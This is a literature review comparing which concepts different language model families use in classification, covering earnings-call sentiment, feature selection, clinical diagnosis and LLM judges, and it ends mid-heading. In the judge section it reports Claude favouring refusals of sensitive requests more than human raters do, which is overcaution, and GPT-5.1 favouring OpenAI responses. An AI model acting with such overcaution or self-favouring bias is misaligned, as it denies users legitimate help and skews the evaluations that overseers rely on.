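The closest study of sentiment across model families compares the reasons models give for their scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from seven developers the transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Each model received the same instructions, definition of sentiment and scale from −1 to +1, and returned a score with a short justification based on specific language in the transcript. The models also scored 12 other measures,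 such as political risk and the clarity of management's answers.

The models ranked the calls similarly on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85 between pairs of models, the highest of the 13 measures, which averaged 0.52. The researchers also split the variation in scores into differences between transcripts that were shared across models, differences in how high each model scored overall, and differences in how individual models scored particular transcripts. The shared differences between transcripts accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores but only 34% on average across the measures. Sentiment seems to be unusually easy, so we can't assume that models that agree on it will also agree on other ways of classifying text.

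The written justifications for sentiment had an average similarity of 0.69. Boustanifar and Mansouri take this as a sign that models can agree on scores without agreeing on reasoning. But the 0.69 can't be compared directly with the 0.85 correlation between scores, because text similarity and correlation are on different scales. There are also no baselines for it from repeated runs or unrelated calls.

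Models sometimes cited the same feature of a transcript as evidence for opposite conclusions. For example, two models could both name "gives cautious answers about next year", one as a bad sign and the other as a sign of honesty. Matching concepts by name alone would count this as agreement, so a comparison should also record which class each concept supports.

Other studies of stated reasons had similar results. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgements, Claude and Gemini matched the majority human label about equally often, but Gemini's moral grounds were further from people's than Claude's were. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), when models gave the same score as a human rater, their reasons for high scores clustered tightly, even between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from different developers,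 while their reasons for low scores were more scattered. If the same is true of reviews, two model families might name the same concepts for one class and different ones for the other, and a single similarity score for the whole list would hide this difference.

For topics there is even less evidence. Le Bail and colleagues included news topics, but they compared extraction methods and not the models' concepts.

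### Choosing predictors from the same list

When models choose from a fixed list, their choices can overlap a great deal. In *AI-Driven Feature Selection Using Only Survey Variable Descriptions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-70B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 the names and descriptions of 214 variables from an American survey of adolescents aged 12 to 16 who had never tried tobacco, but none of the adolescents' answers. Each model rated from 0 to 1 how important each variable was for predicting which adolescents would be using e-cigarettes at the next round of the survey. The researchers averaged the ratings over 15 runs.

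The four models' lists of the top 50 variables had 31 in common. Four lists of 50 variables chosen at random would share fewer than one on average. The shared variables included the influence of family and friends, beliefs about the risks of tobacco, access to it, and exposure to advertising.

These choices were also useful for prediction. A classifier trained on the 30 variables that Qwen rated highest reached an AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.768 for all 214 variables. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random adolescent who vapes above a random one who doesn't.) This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the classifiers for different lists used different numbers of participants, so the results don't show which model chose best.

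Shared knowledge would explain the overlap just as well as the shared reasoning process that Zhang and colleagues suggest. The models may have learned, for example, the widely known fact that teenagers whose friends vape are more likely to vape. They may also have learned from published research, including Le's 2023 analysis of the same survey, which found predictors in similar domains. The models were given no cases to classify, so their ratings show which variables they expect to matter. Similarly, if several model families were asked to list the typical features of a negative film review from the class name alone, their lists would probably overlap, even if the models responded to different features when reading actual reviews.

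The task format also made overlap more likely. Every model rated the same 214 descriptions, so none could add a variable of its own or reword one. Averaging 15 runs removed much of the random variation too. Models that name concepts freely in a single run would probably overlap less.

### Family resemblance in invented properties

Better evidence of family resemblance comes from a different kind of task, in which models write properties in their own words. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models pairs of unrelated things and asked them to invent something new from each pair. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 combined opera and documentary film into a "testimony opera", and Gemini 3.7 Flash combined them into a "docu-opera". Both models said their invention used archival footage and took its melodies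 from recorded speech.

The researchers converted each property to an embedding and treated two properties as the same if their similarity was in the top 1% of all pairs. Two inventions matched if they shared at least two properties. Models from the same developer produced matching inventions 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% for models from different developers. The tendency was strongest for DeepSeek and Anthropic, whose models matched 12.2 and 11.1 percentage points more often than expected. But OpenAI's models matched one another slightly less often than they matched other developers' models.

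The models in this study were asked to invent things, not classify texts, and the researchers rewarded original answers. Families might resemble one another more when naming what separates two groups of reviews, because the reviews limit which answers are reasonable. The study also suggests that the task can matter more than the family. When models had to blend two things into one, 37.3% of inventions matched one from another model, compared with 2.6% when they worked by analogy. A family effect measured in one task may therefore be much larger or smaller in another.

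### Where GPT-4o and people disagree about film reviews

Reviews that people and a model label differently can help show which concepts the model uses. Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues studied such cases in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (2026). They had GPT-4o classify 150,030 sentences and parts of sentences from film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and compared its labels with the average rating of at least three people.

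GPT-4o agreed with people on about 71% of the items, and most disagreements involved the neutral class. It gave the opposite label in 2,735 cases, under 2% of the total. In 2,505 of these, people rated the text positive and GPT-4o labelled it negative. The researchers read 457 of the 2,735 cases, chosen to include about as many of each kind of reversal, and sorted them by what made the text hard to judge.

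They attribute 175 cases to context, where the verdict depends on something outside the review, such as who is watching or what other films the viewer knows. For example, a reviewer wrote, "Every sequel you skip will be two hours gained." People rated this strongly negative, but GPT-4o called it positive. The sentence means that the film would waste the viewer's time, but it uses cheerful words such as "gained". A model could well treat wasted time as a reason for a negative label and still fail to recognize it here.

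The other 282 cases involved how the text is phrased. They include 72 that mix praise and criticism, 46 comparisons, 30 cases of sarcasm and 103 that fit no specific category. In another 25, the reviewer describes coping with unpleasant feelings. One of these reviewers said they now leave a light on at night because the final scenes were so terrifying. People took this as praise and GPT-4o took it as criticism. The concept "says the film was frightening" can evidently count towards different classes for people and for a model, and probably for different models too.

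When the researchers judged these texts themselves, they sided with GPT-4o 44% of the time. They agreed with 71% of its positive labels but only 18% of its negative ones. Many of the quoted texts with a negative human label have an average human rating of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, right at the researchers' cut-off between negative and neutral. Calling these texts negative overstates how much people and GPT-4o disagree.

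Some items are also hard to judge because they are only fragments. People rated "Going to win any academy awards" as positive, while GPT-4o labelled it negative. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o wrongly assumed a common phrase. The fragment looks like the end of a sentence that began with "isn't", so GPT-4o may have recognised the usual wording.

Messerschmidt and colleagues argue that GPT-4o relies too much on surface cues such as "funnier" and "great". This is plausible, but they didn't edit the texts to test it. They also categorised only the 457 disagreements. Thirty of these involved sarcasm, but without knowing how many sarcastic reviews GPT-4o labelled correctly, we can't conclude that sarcasm causes errors. They tested only one model, so the results don't show whether Llama or Gemini would misclassify the same reviews. Giving the 457 texts to other model families would be an easy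 way to find out.

### What could make models similar or different

Models can agree because the text leaves little room for disagreement. If every paragraph of a review complains of wasted time, any competent model would probably name that concept. On BoolQ, word matching, which uses no language model, often picked the same sentence as the models, which suggests that the text itself explains part of their agreement on sentences. Agreement is more informative when the texts are mixed or ambiguous.

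The prompt can also make models more alike. Most of these studies gave every model the same instructions, which can't explain the differences between models but may explain some of the similarity. Of the studies here, only the one by Chlenski and colleagues varied the prompt to test this. On ANLI, more detailed instructions raised the average $r^2$ between models' log-odds from 0.39 to 0.48. Models can still disagree when they share a prompt. Boustanifar and Mansouri had models count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide the total by the length of the transcript. The models' results had an average correlation of only 0.23, the lowest of all the measures. But language models may count badly, so the low correlation could reflect arithmetic errors more than different concepts of specificity.

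The overlap in the tobacco study most likely comes from shared training text and shared conventions, but none of these studies can confirm this because none varied what the models learned from. In the earnings calls, the models' sentiment scores correlated at 0.85 with one another, but their average correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. The models evidently share an idea of sentiment that differs from counting positive and negative words. They could have learned it from the same web pages, from similar human feedback or from text written by other models.

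It's just as hard to say what makes models differ. Results from the smallest Qwen model show that size matters at the extreme, but Chlenski and colleagues didn't compare families at matched sizes. Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, also has a large effect. The base versions of the Qwen models, which hadn't gone through it, barely distinguished "true" from "false" questions at any size. The instruction-tuned versions did, and the larger ones did so more clearly. These results show that post-training affects how confidently a model answers, but they don't show whether it changes which evidence the model uses.

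Verbosity could create differences between models or hide them, because a longer list is more likely both to match another list and to include something unusual. Models in the creativity study described each invention with 3.8 properties on average, and any difference in description length between developers' models would affect how often their inventions matched. The tobacco study avoids this problem because its models gave only numbers.

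Researchers could partly test these explanations with open models, by removing the same complaints from the same reviews and measuring the effect on a Qwen and a Llama model of similar size, each in its base and instruction-tuned versions. If the effects differed more between the base and tuned versions than between Qwen and Llama, post-training would be a more likely cause than the developers' choice of training text. The base models would probably need a few solved examples in the prompt to produce usable labels, so the tuned models would need the same examples for a fair comparison.

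## Which concepts do models use in diagnosis, and do clinicians share them?

Most illnesses have an official list of findings that count towards a diagnosis, whereas nobody has published such a list for what makes a film review negative. Language models have learned from many of the manuals and textbooks that contain these lists, so a model asked for its reasons can name the right criteria even if it didn't check the patient's record for them.

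The texts and labels cause problems too. Many studies use discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they already know the diagnosis, so a summary may state it or hint at it. The labels usually come from billing codes, which trained coders assign after reading the record. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* that the codes for a stay often include some that coders copied from earlier visits or added for billing.

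### Personality disorders in patients' own words

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of models' reasons with clinicians' reasons, but it covers only seven people. It used transcripts of long interviews in Polish about their lives. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was a healthy volunteer. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis.

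Sixteen models and variants read the transcripts, as did three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists who had never met the patients. Each named a diagnosis, rated its severity from 0 to 3, and justified both answers in up to 100 words. The models did this three times per transcript.

| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases recognised | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Narcissistic cases recognised | 3.5% | 33.3% |
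| Healthy case recognised | 87.5% | 60.0% |

The professionals named the right diagnosis 51.4% of the time (one of the six declined to give definite labels). Twelve of the 16 models scored 57.1%, or 12 out of 21, which is the score a model gets if it always recognises the borderline and healthy cases and always misses the narcissistic ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 71.4%, because it also recognised one narcissistic case. On severity, the professionals were right 35.7% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.7%. Averaged over both tasks, the two Gemini models scored 65.5% and the professionals 43.6%. Each of the seven transcripts accounts for 14 points of a score, so these gaps are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

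Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoided "narcissistic" because developers train them to be agreeable and the word is insulting. The models rated the severity of these cases correctly more often than the professionals did (41% against 22%), so they detected that something was wrong. But the researchers didn't test their explanation, for example by asking the models for the same diagnosis under a neutral name.

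To compare the justifications, the researchers looked for words that were unusually common in one group's writing, using a statistic that accounts for the professionals having written much less. The professionals' characteristic words included "patient", "one's own", "others", "interpersonal", "image", "time" and "future". They also included "lack of" and "data", because several professionals complained that a transcript wasn't enough for a diagnosis. The models more often wrote "severe", "severity", "moderate", "persistent", "chronic", "rigid", "entrenched", "patterns" and "violence".

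Some of the models' characteristic words may come from the prompt, so they are weak evidence that models think about categories while clinicians think about the person. "Severity", "moderate" and "severe" appear in the prompt's rating scale. The prompt also asked everyone to explain what personality disorders are. The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines them as enduring, inflexible patterns of experience and behaviour, so "persistent", "rigid" and "patterns" may come from the models' answer to that question and have little to do with the patient. "Violence" is more informative because it appears in neither the prompt nor the definition. The professionals received the same questions but often answered only part of them, which would make the models' wording look more distinctive.

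The professionals also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of only 0.11 for their diagnoses. If clinicians reach such different conclusions from the same transcript, they may not have a common set of concepts for a model to share.

A close match between a model's reasons and a clinician's can be just as hard to interpret. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had ten models justify their diagnoses and scored the justifications against an expert panel's reasoning. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the scores for reasoning and diagnosis always differed by less than three points. But a model that has guessed the right disease can list the findings that usually support it, and the panel will probably have listed the same ones. The close scores therefore don't rule out superficial pattern matching, though the paper concludes that they do.

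### How similar the families' justifications are

Drożdż and colleagues also converted each model's justifications into an embedding and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity.

| Family | Models included | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | One model, with and without reasoning | 0.9807 |
| DeepSeek | R1, and V3.1 with and without reasoning | 0.9723 |
| GPT | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort | 0.9588 |
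| Gemini | 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | 0.9573 |
| All models | All 16 | 0.9348 |

Every family's average similarity is above the overall average, but the table makes models from the same family look more alike than they are. The Qwen figure compares a model with itself. The GPT figure includes six comparisons between versions of GPT-5, which average 0.9872. Without them, the GPT average is about 0.94. Models from different families also average about 0.94, excluding Llama, whose scores are unusually low. So distinct GPT models resemble one another no more than they resemble other developers' models, mainly because GPT-4o's similarity to the GPT-5 versions is only about 0.91. The two Gemini models are still more similar than average, but they are only one pair.

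Llama 3.3 70B had an average similarity of 0.8648 to the other models, almost as low as the professionals' 0.8524, probably because its Polish was poor. Its justifications contained grammatical errors, words that don't exist and fragments unrelated to the sentence. An embedding model is likely to place such text far from fluent Polish even if the reasons are the same. Llama's diagnoses were good enough to tie for third place, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood the transcripts. A Polish speaker could test this explanation by correcting the language without changing the reasons, then recomputing the similarities.

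The professionals' low similarity is hard to interpret for the same reason. They wrote much less than the models, two of them copied passages from the transcripts, and one gave no justification for healthy diagnoses. The embedding can't distinguish these writing habits from a difference in clinical concepts.

### Dementia concepts from a textbook

A list of criteria can also be useful in itself. In *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025) used one to sort 7,450 discharge summaries, labelled by billing code, into Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia (caused by poor blood supply to the brain), other dementias and no dementia.

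GPT-4 took the concepts from the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine*, without seeing any patient's notes. It rewrote the chapter on dementia as 294 statements, each about one finding, such as "The patient exhibits agitation". The researchers removed nonsensical ones such as "The patient exhibits thalamus", reworded others and kept 254. GPT-4 then marked every summary "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each concept, which took more than 50 days. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the type of dementia from these marks.

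A regression on the concepts GPT-4 marked in each summary was right for 72% of the test summaries. A regression on words and short phrases reached 64%, and GPT-4 reached 48% when it read the summary and chose the diagnosis itself. GPT-4's direct diagnoses were of little use, since always answering "no dementia" would be right for 47% of the whole collection. The concept regression had the advantage of learning from thousands of coded examples, including whatever habits the coders had. Its weights therefore describe how the concepts relate to billing codes and don't show what GPT-4 responds to when it diagnoses.

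Some of the highest weights make medical sense. Blocked arteries in several regions of the brain counted towards vascular dementia, and loss of conceptual knowledge counted towards Alzheimer's. Others are odd, such as poor concentration counting towards a diagnosis of no dementia. GPT-4's marks may partly explain the odd weights. They matched human marks 86% of the time across ten concepts, but only 50% of the time for forgetfulness, a central symptom. For instance, GPT-4 marked a patient as forgetful because she didn't know her home medications, whereas the researchers marked her "uncertain", since she may never have known them.

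### A concept that leaks the diagnosis

Kashyap and colleagues deleted "dementia", "Alzheimer's" and similar terms from the summaries so that the notes wouldn't give away the answer. Here is an invented summary after such a deletion:

> 81-year-old woman admitted after a fall. Daughter describes two years of getting lost on the way home from the shops. History of ____, followed by the memory clinic. Home medications: amlodipine, Aricept.

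Aricept, a brand name of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, was among the strongest predictors of Alzheimer's disease in the word-based regression. It had therefore also remained in the real summaries after the deletion.

Suppose a researcher has summaries of 100 patients with Alzheimer's and 100 with vascular dementia. "Takes Aricept" applies to 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, and "gets lost in familiar places" applies to 40 and 20. The drug has an information gain of 0.21 bits and the symptom 0.03, so the drug ranks higher. But patients take Aricept because a doctor has already diagnosed them. In notes from the same patients' first visits, before anyone prescribed the drug, its information gain is zero. If getting lost is as common in those notes as in the summaries, its information gain is still 0.03 bits.

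The usual tests don't catch this leak. Two annotators would agree on who takes Aricept. Deleting the word would probably lower a model's log-odds of Alzheimer's, so the concept would pass an edit test. A clinician would also accept the prescription as evidence of the disease. The researcher has to check when the information entered the record and leave out anything that depends on the diagnosis.

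A concept's wording can also leak the diagnosis. The strongest predictor of vascular dementia in the concept-based regression was "memory loss that may be less prominent than in Alzheimer's disease". To judge whether this applies, GPT-4 has to compare the patient with a typical Alzheimer's patient, which is a large part of telling the two diseases apart.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) estimated how much such hints help. They asked models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for emergency admissions to an American hospital. The models read a reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived, a language model's summary of the hospital's notes, or the patient history in the discharge summary. The table gives the average accuracy of three Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4.

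| Text | Accuracy | Accuracy with diagnosis names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the arrival record | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary by a language model | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names lowered every score by about four points but left the gaps as wide as before, because other words also point to the diagnosis. A simple classifier based on word counts relied on words such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut), which strongly suggests gastrointestinal haemorrhage. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the hospital's data don't include the history a doctor takes on arrival, when a patient may well have mentioned black stools. A Llama model added later had the largest gaps, so models from several families benefit from these hints. If models from two families produce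 the same concepts after processing discharge summaries, they may both be drawing on what the doctor wrote when the diagnosis was already known.

### Directions for groups of diseases

Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for diagnostic concepts in models' activations rather than in their answers. They used 8,617 discharge summaries and kept only the main billing code from each, to avoid less reliable codes. They grouped these codes into the 17 broad chapters of ICD-9, such as diseases of the circulatory or respiratory system. They studied five Qwen models and six Gemma models, using sparse autoencoders that came mostly from other researchers.

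For each summary, they averaged the model's activations over all tokens and used the autoencoder to convert the average into a list of feature activations $z$. The direction for chapter $C$ is

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar z_{C} - \bar z_{\text{not }C}),$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average features of summaries inside and outside the chapter, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns features back into the model's own coordinates. Single features already separated the chapters well. The best one for each chapter reached an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models, where 0.5 is chance.

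To check that the features respond to clinical content, the researchers took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active in the Qwen models on other texts. A bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten. Summaries from the neighbouring chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6, and sentences about sport or food almost none. Short texts give features fewer chances to respond, but the neighbouring summaries are full-length, so length can't explain their low counts. These counts are surprisingly low, because features that respond to all the summaries from their own chapter and so few from other chapters should have a higher AUC than the one reported.

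In the causal test, the researchers added the direction of the correct chapter to each model's activations while the model tried to choose that chapter from 17 lettered options. They used half of the summaries to choose the layer and strength, and the other half to measure the effect. The probability of the correct letter rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models. In the Gemma models it rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points, and for two of the six the confidence interval included zero.

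Four controls replaced the direction with one built from shuffled labels, the direction of a wrong chapter, a random direction, or the vector that directly favours the correct letter. The letter's vector didn't reproduce the effect, so the chapter direction didn't work just by favouring one letter. Random directions helped far less than the chapter direction in the Qwen models, but in two Gemma models they did as well or slightly better. In the smaller Gemma model without instruction training, the chapter direction beat random ones by 4.1 points, but 3.5 of those points came from random directions making the model worse.

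Both families represent the broad area of disease as a direction that a simple method can read, and pushing the models along it usually helps. The evidence that the models use these directions is good for Qwen but weak for Gemma. Both families also responded similarly to an assigned role. Ten of the models became 2.9 to 11.2 points more accurate when the prompt told them they were specialists in the right field, though naming the field is a strong hint. The wrong specialty made little difference.

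The results are weak evidence of which concepts lead a model to a diagnosis. A direction for "circulatory disease" represents the class itself, so it is closer to a paraphrase of the label than to a concept such as "chest pain on exertion". The summaries also still contained the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a model could get the answer from there. From the sense organs onwards, the code ranges in the prompt were off by one chapter. For example, "Diseases of the Sense Organs" was listed with 390 to 459, the range for circulatory disease, so a model that had learned the codes would have had two conflicting descriptions of the same option.

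The study also tested whether clinicians prefer answers that activate the relevant direction more strongly. An orthopaedic surgeon in training and a medical student compared answers by one Qwen model to 38 questions about bones and joints. They preferred the answer with the stronger activation in 55.7% of all comparisons, and in 76% of those in the quarter where the activations differed most. The model had written some of the answers in the role of another kind of specialist, and the raters complained that these drifted towards blood diseases. The activation may therefore mainly indicate whether an answer stays on topic.

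### Findings that clinicians accept and reject

In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) examined more directly which individual findings affect a diagnosis. They split each of 500 structured cases into eight findings and showed five open models every combination of those findings. For each one, they recorded the margin, which is how far the log-probability of a diagnosis exceeds that of its closest rival. They then calculated the interaction between findings, which is how much their joint effect on the margin differs from the sum of their separate effects. If cough alone raises the margin for pneumonia by 1, fever alone raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5, their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

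Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest interactions without knowing which model they came from. They accepted 111 as clinically valid, called 8 questionable and rejected 11. All 11 involved findings that the patient didn't have. For example, the absence of recent travel made a model more confident of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so the rejection rate doesn't estimate how often models make such mistakes. The reviewers also may not have relied on the same findings themselves, even when they accepted an interaction as valid.

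In all five models, which include relatives of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, between 87% and 90% of the total interaction strength came from findings that plausibly support the diagnosis or favour a competing one. The models may still have relied on different findings, because these percentages don't measure how much each finding contributed.

The audit also found that some cases leaked the diagnosis by mentioning a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, when the patient had the same disease. Removing that item from one case lowered Qwen's margin by 9.5 but left its diagnosis unchanged, while BioMistral's margin fell by 6.1 and its diagnosis changed. Listing "family history of the disease" as a concept for both models would not show this difference.

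Testing findings one at a time would have missed all 11 interactions that the reviewers rejected, and testing pairs would have found four of them. The comparison favours combinations of three because the researchers drew the reviewed examples from a search that included them. Still, an edit test that removes only one symptom can easily make a model's use of the evidence look more sensible than it is.

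## Which concepts decide a model's judgement of response quality?

An LLM judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these judgements to rank and train chatbots, so a judge's quirks can spread to other models. There is no official definition of a "better" response, and even a written rubric usually doesn't specify how much each criterion counts.

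### Classifying pairs

The two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". Neither class has typical texts, because the same response can be better than one response and worse than another. A concept can separate the classes only if the two responses differ in it. If both refuse a request, refusal can't explain the choice, however much it affects the model's judgement of other pairs.

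Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, express this as a logistic regression. Let $z_j$ be positive if response A shows concept $j$ more than response B, negative if B shows it more, and zero if they don't differ. Then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\alpha$ absorbs any preference for whichever response comes first. A positive $\beta_j$ means that the concept goes with winning.

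They report the size of an effect as Δ win-rate. This is the predicted probability that A wins when A shows the concept more, minus the same probability when B does, with the length difference held fixed. If the order of the responses has no effect and the response with more of the concept wins a share $w$ of the comparisons, then

$$\Delta = w - (1-w) = 2w - 1.$$

A Δ of 20 points thus means that the response with the concept wins 60% of the time, not 70%.

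The responses in a dataset also limit which preferences it can reveal. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had the same instructions. In PRISM, the responses come from 21 models and differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that deliberately expressed diverse values, so they differ in content, for example between luxury and budget travel. A judge's preference for budget travel could easily go unnoticed on PRISM.

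### Five ways to extract the concepts

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) is the most direct study of judges. It combined pairs of answers from PRISM, Community Alignment and LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would decide those comparisons. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged the remaining 27,734 pairs.

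An embedding model turned every prompt and response into 1,536 numbers, from which the researchers extracted 32 features by each of five methods:

- Differential PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which the embeddings of paired responses differ most.
- A differential SAE describes each of these differences with about four of its 32 features.
- A larger SAE learns 128 features, and a regression keeps the 32 that best predict the judge's verdicts.
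- Supervised PCA first trains a small neural network to predict the verdicts from the prompt and responses, then looks for directions in its second-to-last layer.
- A supervised SAE does the same with an SAE in place of PCA.

GPT-5.1 read the five response pairs on which a feature was strongest and described how the responses differed. GPT-5 mini then applied the description to 100 other pairs. A feature counted as interpretable if GPT-5 mini's answers matched the feature's activations significantly better than chance. To measure predictive accuracy, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to all 32 features and computed its AUC.

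| Method | Interpretable features, out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Differential SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE with selection | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The differential SAE produced far more interpretable concepts than PCA and was almost as accurate. But an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 is modest, and it includes the 14 features without a reliable description, so the named concepts leave most of the judges' choices unexplained.

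The supervised methods predict much better, but hardly any of their features have a usable name. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between the embeddings and the verdicts is strongly nonlinear. A judge might, for instance, favour detail in answers to some requests and brevity in answers to others. The scores may be inflated, because the researchers split the pairs at random twice, once to train the network and once to test the features, and don't say whether the two splits match. If the splits differ, most of the test pairs were also used to train the network.

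These features describe the texts, not the judge's computation, since the differential SAE would be the same for any judge. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead places an SAE inside a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score. GPT-4o described one of that SAE's features as structured, analytical content and another as ethical considerations such as privacy. Outsiders can't place an SAE inside the three closed judges here.

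### Where the judges agree and differ

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the judges on the 18 named concepts from the differential SAE. They used the same pairs, features and descriptions for all three, so the proposer and annotator can't explain any difference between the judges. The table compares the judges' Δ win-rates with those of human raters.

| Concept | Judges compared with human raters |
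|---|---|
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude about 4 points lower; GPT-5.1 and Gemini closer to humans |
| Fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | Claude and GPT-5.1 about 6 points lower |
| Expresses a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI | Negative for Claude only |
| Stresses concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty | Positive for all three judges, negative for humans |
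| Speaks of personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy | Negative for everyone, but at least 7 points lower for the judges |

The judges all prefer concreteness, and they favour empathy over talk of personal growth more strongly than people do. They differ from each other mostly on refusals and disclaimers, where Claude is the most cautious. Each concept contrasts two qualities, so the fourth row doesn't show whether the judges reward concreteness or penalise uncertainty. Wedgwood and colleagues chose these concepts because judges and humans differed on them, so the table shows little about how much the two differ in general.

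The verdicts show a similar pattern. Each judge agreed with the human raters on 68% to 71% of the pairs, and with the other two judges on an average of about 82%. These averages imply that any two judges agreed on between 81% and 83% of the pairs, so no two stand out as especially alike.

The order of the responses affected Claude's verdicts more than GPT-5.1's or Gemini's. The order was random, so a judge unaffected by it would choose the second response half the time. Claude chose it 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 52.1%. If Claude's verdicts are otherwise stable, it must have chosen whichever response came second in at least 22% of pairs (2 × 0.612 − 1). No concept decided the verdict in those pairs, which pulls Claude's Δ win-rates towards zero, so its preference for refusals may be stronger than the table shows.

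A concept can also help explain a known bias. GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than humans did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and humans didn't, the concept of fulfilling or refusing inappropriate requests was active. Wedgwood and colleagues think this accounts for part of the apparent favouritism. But four of the 32 features are active for each pair, so the average feature is active in an eighth of all pairs, and finding this one in a quarter of the disagreements is only suggestive.

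### Legal and academic advice

Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5.1 alone on 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics. They used Reddit users' votes as the human preferences.

On the legal forum, GPT-5.1 was more wary than Reddit users of advice to take active steps. Its Δ win-rate was about 16 points higher than theirs both for focusing on facts and formal processes instead of suggesting surveillance technology or lawsuits, and for giving detailed advice that goes beyond telling the user to contact the police. Users gave high ratings to automated comments that point to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. On the academic forum, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal comments, while users preferred shorter and more casual ones.

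GPT-5.1 agreed with the users only about 30% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so GPT-5.1 must have usually picked the comments that users liked less, unless the labels were reversed. The paper doesn't explain the figure. But Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users favour informal language, and prefer anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance. That fits the result for the academic forum, which makes reversed labels less likely. Reddit votes may just be a poor measure of the quality that a judge is supposed to assess, since a joke can earn more votes than sound advice.

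### Human raters are not one judge

The gap between judges and humans also depends on which humans took part. Movva and colleagues applied a separate differential SAE to each of seven collections of human preferences.

| Collection | Concept | Δ win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, made for training helpful and harmless assistants | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
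| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |

By the formula above, a refusal wins only about 35% of comparisons on LMArena, whereas HH-RLHF annotators favour refusing violent or illegal requests. The gap of four to six points between Claude and the human average looks small compared with this disagreement among people. That average comes from three collections, and a different mix could widen the gap or reverse it.

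Annotators within one dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win-rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs.

The annotators probably disfavoured sustainability because it was an irrelevant addition to the responses, though the result is easily misread as indifference to the environment. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model judge could show the same negative effect for the same reason and still favour sustainability when the user asks about it.

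### Principles written by a model

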